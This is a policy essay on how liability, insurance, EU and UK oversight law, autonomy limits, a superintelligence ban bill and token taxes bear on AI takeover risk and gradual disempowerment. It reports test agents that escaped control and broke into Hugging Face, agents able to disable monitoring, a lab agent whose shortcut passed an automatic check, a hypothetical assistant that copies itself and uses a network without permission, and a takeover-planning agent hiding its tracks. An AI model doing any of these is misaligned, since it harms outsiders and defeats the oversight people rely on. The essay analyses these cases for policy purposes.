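Some firms set their own limits on autonomous AI. In KPMG's third-quarter *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025), 61% of respondents said they were not yet comfortable with autonomous agents and would require human oversight, up from 45% a quarter earlier. In another KPMG survey, which Cybersecurity Dive covered, 43% had barred agents from acting autonomously in certain high-risk uses, and nearly 60% planned to have employees validate every output.

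The sharpest change came in a KPMG survey of technology companies released in October 2026. *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice* (Blake, 2026) reports that the share barring autonomous decisions in some high-risk uses rose from 22% to 67% in one quarter. KPMG's second-quarter survey covered 100 leaders in each industry (KPMG, 2026). If the October sample was similar in size, the rise is far too large to be due to chance, though a change in the question or in who answered could explain some of it.

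*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a similar retreat among firms that deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75% said they let agents make some changes to live software after automated checks alone, or were preparing to allow this within a year, compared with 56% in August. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, so alarm about it may have contributed, but two monthly surveys cannot establish that.

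These limits still allow a great deal of delegation. Every technology company in KPMG's October survey had deployed agents, and a firm that bars agents from one kind of decision may let them make thousands of others. EY (2026) found in a September survey of senior AI executives that controls were not keeping pace with the deployment of autonomous systems, so firms may announce limits before they can enforce them.

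Blake describes firms as sorting decisions by how much damage an error would do and whether they could reverse it. A limit based on these criteria lasts longer than a maximum error rate, because a large payment remains irreversible however good the agent becomes. But the firm can lift the limit if it starts losing business while waiting for approval.

### When the firm has to pay

The shop in the earlier example dropped its $5 reviews at a 0.2% error rate because each review saved it only $2.40, even though every error also cost outsiders $8,000. The reviews would be worthwhile again only if the shop expected liability to make it pay at least 27% of the outsiders' losses. If half the victims traced their loss to the shop and half of those won in court, the shop would pay only 25% and would still let the clerk go.

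The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for some victims to win compensation. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software and AI systems. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the producer was negligent. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult. If the shop imported unsafe chargers from outside the EU, it would be liable for a fire whether a human buyer or an AI agent had chosen them.

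The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of private data, but not a purely financial loss such as a wrongly refused loan. Victims of other harms must rely mainly on national law. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to claim for a broader range of damage by introducing a presumption of fault, but the European Commission abandoned it in 2025. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) cites its withdrawal as one reason why the European rules remain ambiguous.

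In North America, courts have mostly applied existing law to AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800 in total. The decision does not bind other courts, and that sum would not pay for much human review. But an airline that gives thousands of passengers the same wrong answer could owe far more.

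*Mobley v. Workday* concerns liability for software's decisions rather than its statements. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's screening software and received only rejections, one at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In 2024 a federal judge in California let him sue Workday as the employers' agent, partly because companies could otherwise avoid discrimination law by handing the screening to a supplier. In 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

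Some American states have barred the defence that Air Canada tried. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A 2024 Utah law prevents firms from blaming generative AI for breaches of the state's consumer-protection rules. Victims must still prove the rest of their case, including who was responsible for the AI.

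Identifying the company responsible for a harm can be difficult when many agents are involved. Arbel and colleagues imagine a man who asks his AI assistant to speed up his internet connection. It creates 17 copies of itself and consults agents from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Every company involved blames something else, and some of the agents no longer exist. The man could not have foreseen this, so holding him liable would do little to prevent it. Liability does less to encourage review when victims often cannot identify a responsible company.

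### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that OpenAI broke the state's unfair-competition law and created a public nuisance. Bonta also wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

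Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". If it was, that would remove one obstacle to holding OpenAI liable. He alleges that the company removed safeguards from its experimental models, tested them in an environment with known weaknesses and missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. It has told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

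OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising misaligned behaviour. The court has not yet tested Bonta's allegations.

The case matters beyond the sum at stake because OpenAI was testing the agents and had not sold them. Unlike a rule about commercial delegation, liability can apply wherever agents are running if they harm someone outside the company. Bonta's complaint that the public should not "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments is about external costs.

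The case could also affect what companies disclose. Bonta supports his claims with OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks and its October report that internal agents could disable monitoring. Other companies might conclude that candid research reports will help the people who sue them. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information from his investigators, so staying silent would also be risky. A legal duty to report incidents would give companies less choice about what to disclose.

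When Florida sued OpenAI in June, at least eight other states were already suing the company over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida's suit includes claims for negligence and strict liability and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* notes that treating a chatbot as a product in this way is unusual and could set a precedent. The Florida Attorney General also wants OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to be personally liable. A manager who could lose his own money might keep safeguards that the company would find too expensive.

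### Whether the developer or the user should pay

Liability encourages human review only if it falls on someone who can carry out the review. De Chiara and colleagues model a professional who uses AI to decide whether to go ahead with a risky job. The AI is sometimes right because it has sound information and sometimes only guessing, and the professional can pay to check which.

Suppose an engineer considers 1,000 designs, each worth $1,000 to her if she goes ahead. Of these, 200 would cause $10,000 of harm each to other people. The AI judges 900 designs correctly and guesses on the other 100. It recommends going ahead with 770, of which 50 are guesses, and ten of those guesses are harmful. If the engineer checks the recommendations and detects 60% of the guesses, she drops 30 designs, six of them harmful. This prevents $60,000 of harm and costs her $30,000 in lost business.

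If the engineer is liable, checking is worth up to $30,000 to her, or about $39 per recommendation. If the developer is liable, the $60,000 saving goes to the developer, while she loses the $30,000 and pays for the checks. She will then check only if she cares enough about her reputation or the victims.

Making users liable gives the developer less reason to build an accurate system. In the model, users cannot observe how much the developer has invested in accuracy, so they cannot reward it with a higher price. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that users should be liable only when their checking is critical, and that liability should move to the developer once the technology is accurate enough without that checking, even though users then stop doing it.

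Two of their results complicate this advice. Better AI can lead users to stop checking while checking is still worthwhile for society. And if people become better at checking, the developer may invest less, which makes the AI less accurate. The law could also make developers liable only when the user had checked properly, but then a court would have to establish whether the user did.

Companies can also shift liability by contract. Microsoft has promised to protect paying customers who are sued for copyright infringement over material its AI generated. In the model, such a promise encourages people to adopt the AI and commits the developer to improving it. It may also give customers less reason to check what they publish.

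### Reviewers who take the blame

Within a firm, liability can fall on someone with little control over the AI. Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking away from the road. Uber disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and that software failed to identify Herzberg correctly. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but Uber had given her a dull job monitoring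 a car that seldom required her to intervene.

A firm may pay for a review that catches no errors if the review shifts liability to someone else. Suppose a shop pays a clerk $5 to sign off on each order an AI handles, and the signature shifts half of any $2,000 loss from the shop to the clerk or the clerk's professional insurer. If 1% of orders lead to such a loss, the signature saves the shop an average of $10 an order, so it is worth buying even if the clerk approves everything unread. Heavier liability could then increase the number of reviewers without preventing any errors, unless courts ask whether those reviewers had the time, information and authority to stop the AI.

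### What insurance adds

Insurance can give a business a financial reason to pay for review before anything goes wrong. Suppose the law made the shop pay for all the harm to outsiders. On 100,000 orders with a 0.2% error rate, it would face $1.6 million in claims a year, and the clerk would prevent $960,000 of them. An insurer that could verify the clerk's work could lower the premium by about that amount. Since the reviews cost $500,000, the shop would save money by keeping the clerk.

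If the insurer charges the same premium with or without the reviews, the shop gains $260,000 by dropping them, just as it did without liability. Insurance therefore slows delegation only if the premium or the conditions of coverage depend on how the firm supervises its agents.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In January 2026, new standard clauses from Verisk, which drafts policy wording for American insurers, allowed them to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. Insurers can price thousands of separate accidents more easily than one faulty model that harms thousands of customers on the same day. An exclusion leaves the firm to pay for the loss itself, which gives its managers a reason for caution if they know about the exclusion.

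Some companies sell insurance designed for AI. In 2025 Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began offering policies that pay when an AI system performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded to insure agents, links its cover to an audit against its own safety standard. These conditions resemble reliability requirements set by private companies. A client may get cheaper cover by limiting what an agent can do, but an insurer with few past claims cannot yet know which limits prevent the most harm.

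### Harm too large to pay for

Neither liability nor ordinary insurance works well for a catastrophe. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion deploys an agent with a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the firm cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected cost is $1 million. A $5 million safeguard that removed the risk would leave society $95 million better off but the firm $4 million worse off.

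A government could require the firm to insure the full $100 billion, but insurers can also run out of money. Arbel and colleagues point to legal scholar Gabriel Weil's proposal that courts impose extra damages after smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes. If the firm had a 10% chance of such a smaller accident, a penalty of $990 million would add the missing $99 million to its expected costs. That penalty would take nearly everything the firm owns. If the catastrophe were more likely, or the smaller accident less likely, the necessary penalty would be more than the firm could pay.

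The proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening first. Agents that all respond to the same rare trigger might not cause any beforehand, and an agent planning a takeover would have reason to avoid accidents that drew attention to it. After a takeover, no court could make the firm pay damages, so its only financial reason to prevent one is what its owners stand to lose.

### A promise to pay as evidence of skill

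A firm can also accept more liability than the law requires, to show clients that its staff still have the skill to correct the AI. Clients cannot judge that skill from the finished work when AI makes everyone's work look good. *The Institutional Window* explains why a promise to pay for failures can reveal whether the staff have it.

Suppose two firms use an AI that fails on 10% of jobs. One firm's practised staff correct 80% of these failures, while the other's staff correct only 20%. Both firms consider promising to pay clients $10,000 for each bad result they can prove, and clients can prove half of them. The promise would cost the first firm an average of $100 per job and the second $400. If clients will pay an extra $250 per job for the promise, only the first firm gains by making it. The promise then shows clients which firm has skilled staff and gives that firm a commercial reason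 to keep them in practice.

This incentive weakens as AI improves. If the AI fails on 1% of jobs, the promise costs the two firms $10 and $40, so both can afford to make it. They would have to promise $100,000 to reveal the same difference. A small firm might be unable to pay that much, and a court might refuse to enforce the promise.

American courts generally strike down agreed damages that far exceed the client's loss. But when clients can prove only half of all failures, agreed damages have to be at least twice the loss to compensate them on average. English courts allow more, and have upheld a default interest rate four times the standard one. *The Institutional Window* estimates that agreed damages could fully compensate clients in only two of the ten British and American cases it considers, software development and auditing in Britain. Its parameters are rough, and its author runs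 a compliance consultancy. In the other eight cases, firms could instead keep better records of who checked what, so that clients could prove more of the failures.

### Harm with nobody to sue

Suppose the shop's agent makes no errors. Customers and suppliers have no complaints, insurers have no claims to pay, and the agent meets any reliability requirement. But the owner no longer needs human buyers, and as firms across the economy do the same, people lose the influence they had because firms needed them. The dismissed buyers can't sue merely because a machine now does their work, and nobody else can point to a particular loss that the shop caused.

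Robodebt's victims could go to court because each had been issued an unlawful debt. A job applicant can likewise sue over a discriminatory rejection, but the employer could respond by installing a fairer AI. The court would have protected the applicant's rights without giving people any more say over hiring.

A state attorney general can sue without an individual victim, as Bonta did. But California defines a nuisance mainly as something that injures health, offends the senses or obstructs the use of property, and a gradual loss of bargaining power hardly fits that definition. A charge on each automated task, like the one Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose for lost consumer demand, would not require a victim or fault, though a legislature would have to put a price on lost influence.

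Liability and insurance can still slow gradual disempowerment indirectly while agents make costly errors, because they give firms a reason to keep human reviewers, who retain some skill and authority. This benefit shrinks as errors become rarer, and it is small if the reviewers are there only to take the blame. A firm that reserves certain decisions for people, whatever the error rate, preserves their authority for longer. But it can do so only while its owners accept the cost, unless the law imposes the same limit on its rivals.

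## Human oversight rules and limits on autonomous agents

Existing law reserves few decisions for humans, and most of those affect individuals, such as whether someone gets a job or a loan. Hardly any law limits what an AI agent may buy or how many employees it may replace. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed broader limits. Some would restrict agents' autonomy, and others would make agents more expensive for firms to use.

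### Supervising high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 14* page says developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, monitor them, override them and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the firm or agency using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

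The rules generally do not require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is software that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this for the police and border authorities.

Suppose one official oversees software that decides benefit claims. If the software decides 240 claims in her 40-hour week, she has ten minutes for each, but if it decides 24,000, she has only six seconds, even though her stop button still works the same way. A regulator could object because the Act requires oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy, but the Act sets no minimum time per claim.

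These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed most of them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring certain systems into compliance, according to *AI Act update*, a summary by FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation.

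The Act will probably do little to prevent a takeover, because it largely exempts laboratory research. The shop's purchasing agent would probably not count as high-risk.

Its effect on disempowerment should be somewhat larger, because banks and employers will need people with the authority to overrule the software. But they need not keep staff who can do the work themselves. Article 26 requires an organisation to suspend a system it has reason to think is dangerous. If a benefits office had dismissed its claims staff, suspending the system would leave claimants waiting.

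### Decisions made by software alone

The AI Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's income averaging. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and covers simple formulas as well as AI. It restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human review the decision.

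A bank might try to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk sign whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case where the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a credit score and a bank formally decided whether to lend. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the court treated the score itself as the decision because of a finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The law firm Bristows adds in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

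The same reasoning could apply to a clerk who accepts nearly everything an agent recommends. But a careful clerk would also accept nearly everything from a very accurate agent. A court would have to look at how the clerk works, because it could not tell careful review from no review by the approval rate alone.

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would abandon a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states left the change out of a draft compromise, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

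The United Kingdom has already relaxed its version. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed organisations to automate significant decisions, unless those decisions use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention. For most decisions, human review therefore depends on people asking for it afterwards.

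Suppose a lender's software refuses 10,000 applicants, 300 of them wrongly. If 20% of those wrongly refused complain, and 5% of those rightly refused do, reviewers receive 545 cases containing 60 errors. Reviewers then find an error in about one case in nine, which makes it easier to stay attentive than if they checked every refusal and found one in 33. But the other 240 wrongly refused applicants never get a review.

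Both versions let people challenge particular decisions, but they do not stop a bank from dismissing most of its loan officers and keeping a few to handle complaints. They also do little to prevent takeover, since an agent can gain money and access without deciding anything about an individual.

### Whether people can do the overseeing

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that human oversight rules assume abilities most people lack. Green surveyed 41 policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. People often failed to recognise bad advice, and when they overruled an algorithm, they often made the decision worse. Green also warned that requiring human oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable and lets the agency that chose it shift the blame.

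Green would therefore make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could review the case before the agency went ahead. This puts the burden on the agency instead of the clerk, but an agency under pressure to save money could commission a favourable study.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, examine the same problem for AI agents. They observed a computational biology laboratory where researchers tested agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary lab tasks. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the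 automatic check. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

Reading those steps can take longer than the task is worth. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about presidents' birthplaces. The record was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read.

Passi and Singh conclude that people can step in effectively only if they understand the agent, can see what matters in its work and have real control over it. In the products they studied, developers put more effort into approval prompts and stop buttons than into helping users understand what an agent had done. They recommend letting users click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it. Organisations that deploy agents should secure the right to inspect records after an incident, decide in advance who can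 halt an agent or revoke its access, and give overseers the time and training to do the job.

The AI Act already requires much of this on paper, so the difficulty lies in building systems and jobs that comply. Passi and Singh's fieldwork shows in detail how a reviewer can miss an error, but it covers one laboratory and does not measure how often this happens. They also did not test whether their recommendations work. Some designs do help, such as the well-targeted bonus that reduced over-reliance on AI in Holstein and colleagues' experiment. Green would require an agency to gather this kind of evidence from its own staff before relying on their oversight.

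Ineffective oversight could increase the risk of takeover, because a firm that believes someone is watching its agents may give them more access. Keeping a human overseer also does little for human influence if she cannot make an informed objection.

### Restricting what agents can do

A limit on an agent's powers applies even when a reviewer misses a mistake. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) propose a limit for developers. They worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into 17 months later. Their scale of autonomy has five levels, shown here with examples from the shop.

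| Level | What the AI model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | It summarises a supplier's email |
| Router | Which part of the program runs next | It sends a message to purchasing or to refunds |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and what to enter | It chooses a supplier database and a search term |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take and when to stop | It searches, negotiates and orders until the shelves are full |
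| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | It writes its own software for finding and paying suppliers |

Mitchell and colleagues compared the benefits and risks of each level of agent autonomy for values such as safety, privacy and efficiency. They concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that full autonomy has no clear benefit to offset them. They cited a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. Someone overseeing a fast agent may have no such independent information, only the agent's own account.

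Coding agents are useful because they write and run new code, which has since made the claim about benefits hard to defend. In their text, Mitchell and colleagues describe the systems to avoid more narrowly, as those that can write and run new code beyond predefined constraints. A coding agent confined to a secure test environment might then be acceptable. But OpenAI's agents were also in separate test environments, so the rule would depend on how well the confinement worked.

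The scale also measures how an agent works rather than how much harm it could do. A multi-step agent with access to a bank account could do more harm than a fully autonomous one without an internet connection. If the rule covered laboratories, it could make takeover less likely, but it would do little against disempowerment because the shop could still replace all its buyers with a multi-step agent.

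Caps on spending and access directly limit the damage agents can do, but they need careful design. With a limit of $2,000 per order, an agent could still spend $2 million in an afternoon by placing 1,000 orders. A limit of $20,000 a day across all the shop's agents would stop them after ten orders of that size, even if every copy failed at once.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes similar limits on access. An agent would receive permission only for its current task, and could pass only part of that permission to another agent. If monitoring software detected suspicious behaviour, it would cancel the permissions of every agent in the chain. A payment protocol called AP2 already lets a user sign a mandate that caps what an agent may spend. Firms adopt such limits voluntarily, though a bank could insist on them.

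The paper proposes relaxing the limits for agents with a good record. This saves money, but the paper acknowledges that an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy tasks. A fixed spending cap avoids this problem but cannot stop every kind of harm, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to buy anything.

### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw AI far more capable than people, along with systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

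Reason magazine objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that the bill would cover systems people already use. This is a serious objection if the aim is only to prevent superintelligence, though a ban that waited for clear evidence of superintelligence might come too late. Another objection is that developers in other countries could carry on.

The bill would apply to what companies build in their laboratories, unlike rules about customers and products. It could therefore reduce the risk of takeover even if ordinary firms kept delegating to AI. Its effect on disempowerment would come mainly from the pause. If agents stopped improving, human review would remain worth its cost in more kinds of work than it otherwise would. But firms could still replace people in the jobs that existing agents can already do.

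In November, Casar called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would target the way a misaligned agent might influence its successors. Laboratories already rely on agents for much of their research, so lawmakers would have to decide how much help from AI to allow. A ban this narrow would barely change the shop's incentives.

### Taxing the use of AI

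A token tax is a charge on tokens, the units of text that language models process. Irwin and colleagues suggest adding a percentage to what AI companies bill their customers, which the companies would pay to the government of the customer's country. No country has such a tax. Their proposal would exempt small AI companies and might begin only once AI was transforming the economy.

An AI company could under-report its tokens, partly because software can divide the same text into tokens in several ways. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud companies that run the models check the count. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for each type of model, much as Norway taxes oil companies on an official price. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model. The first two methods do not yet work reliably, so a government that introduced the tax today would need the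 inspections. Companies would resist these to protect their secrets.

A firm could also avoid the tax by running a freely available model on its own computers. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such firms. AI companies might also move to countries with lower taxes, although a tax based on where customers are makes this less rewarding.

The larger weakness is that the tax would exempt AI that businesses buy for their own operations. This avoids discouraging investment, but the shop would pay nothing extra when it replaced a buyer with an agent. Even without the exemption, the effect might be small. If a buyer costs $80,000 a year and an agent doing the same work uses $8,000 of tokens, a 10% tax would add $800 to the agent's cost, and only a 900% tax would make the two equally expensive. The tax would also fall as token prices fell. The automation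 tax that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas derive would instead depend on the harm from each automated task, not on the price of the AI.

A token tax would not favour well-supervised agents either, and a version without the exemption would also raise the cost of AI that checks other AI, so the tax would do little to prevent takeover. It could help governments replace the taxes that workers used to pay, but whether it protected human influence would depend on how they spent the money. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using taxes on AI partly to subsidise human participation in important sectors. With the figures above, the tax on 89 agents would cover the extra cost of keeping one human buyer.

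### Keeping track of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring how much influence people have left. Governments could estimate AI's share of the economy separately from labour's and capital's, count the major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and track how much money AI spends without supervision. They could monitor how complex laws become, as a rough sign of whether citizens can still understand them.

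Figures on unsupervised spending would help assess both misalignment and human disempowerment, because they would show how much money a misaligned agent could use and how much control people have lost. But it is hard to tell who actually made a decision. A simple count would record an owner who signs 200 orders a day without reading them as a human decision-maker. Statisticians would need to know whether she understood the alternatives and could have rejected the orders.

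Kulveit and colleagues would limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting AI ownership of assets. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs firms, the harder firms will try to get around it.

They therefore also want to strengthen people's influence. Elections and public consultations could become faster and more representative, and governments could require AI to produce work that people can understand. Understandable work would help citizens argue with officials and make misaligned agents easier to catch. Another proposal is to give people AI delegates that represent their interests in fast negotiations. This could help people who would otherwise have no voice, but the delegates would have to be trustworthy, since misaligned ones would gain access to politics.

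Kulveit and colleagues do not think giving people more direct power would be enough, because if AI came to shape what people believe, a more direct democracy might respond faster to manipulated opinions. They call for research into how a whole society of people and AI systems can keep serving human interests, and admit that nobody yet has a convincing picture of such a society.

### When rivals do not follow the rule

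Suppose a country requires a person to approve every supplier order. If every rival faces the same delay, the rule costs each shop little more than the $5 review. But if foreign shops can answer in seconds, each shop also loses $8 to the four-hour wait. Some of the country's shops may then close or move abroad, and others will press the government to drop the rule.

A firm that voluntarily keeps human review faces the same problem with domestic rivals. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that agents in competitive markets may skip expensive safety checks to offer lower prices or faster service. It recommends mandatory checks for tasks such as handling payments and health data, so that no one can gain by skipping them.

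Governments can reduce the pressure by applying rules based on where the customer is. The AI Act covers foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output, and a token tax would work similarly. But neither would stop Europeans from buying cheaper goods from automated factories abroad. Powerful countries may also retaliate. The United States threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services, and Irwin and colleagues expect similar resistance to token taxes. They suggest that groups of countries adopt the tax together, as the EU did with its rules on privacy and AI.

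The EU's large market has not removed the pressure. The Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's oversight duties as part of a programme to make European companies more competitive, though it also said that the necessary technical standards were late. The pressure could be even stronger for laboratories, because a government may fear that a rival country will gain a lasting military lead while its own researchers wait.

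Caps and human approval of critical decisions come closest to reducing both risks, because they limit what a misaligned agent can do and leave some authority with people. They work best if they apply to laboratories as well as firms and if the people involved can do the work without the agent. The table gives the likely effect of each measure on its own.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
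|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act oversight duties | Most start in December 2027 | Small reduction, since laboratory research is largely exempt | Some reduction if overseers have real authority |
| GDPR Article 22 and the UK version | In force | Almost no effect | Lets individuals challenge decisions, but saves few jobs |
| No fully autonomous agents | Proposal | Reduction if laboratories comply | Little effect, since simpler agents can replace staff |
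| Spending and permission caps | Voluntary | Limit the damage from each failure | Keep large decisions with people |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill before Congress | Possibly a large reduction, but only in the United States | Slows it while AI development is paused |
| Token tax | Proposal | Almost no effect | Depends on how governments spend the revenue |
| Measuring human influence | Proposal | Shows how much agents control | Gives early warning |
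| Human approval of critical decisions | Proposal as a general rule | Reduction if reviewers can detect misconduct | Preserves authority if reviewers keep their skills |
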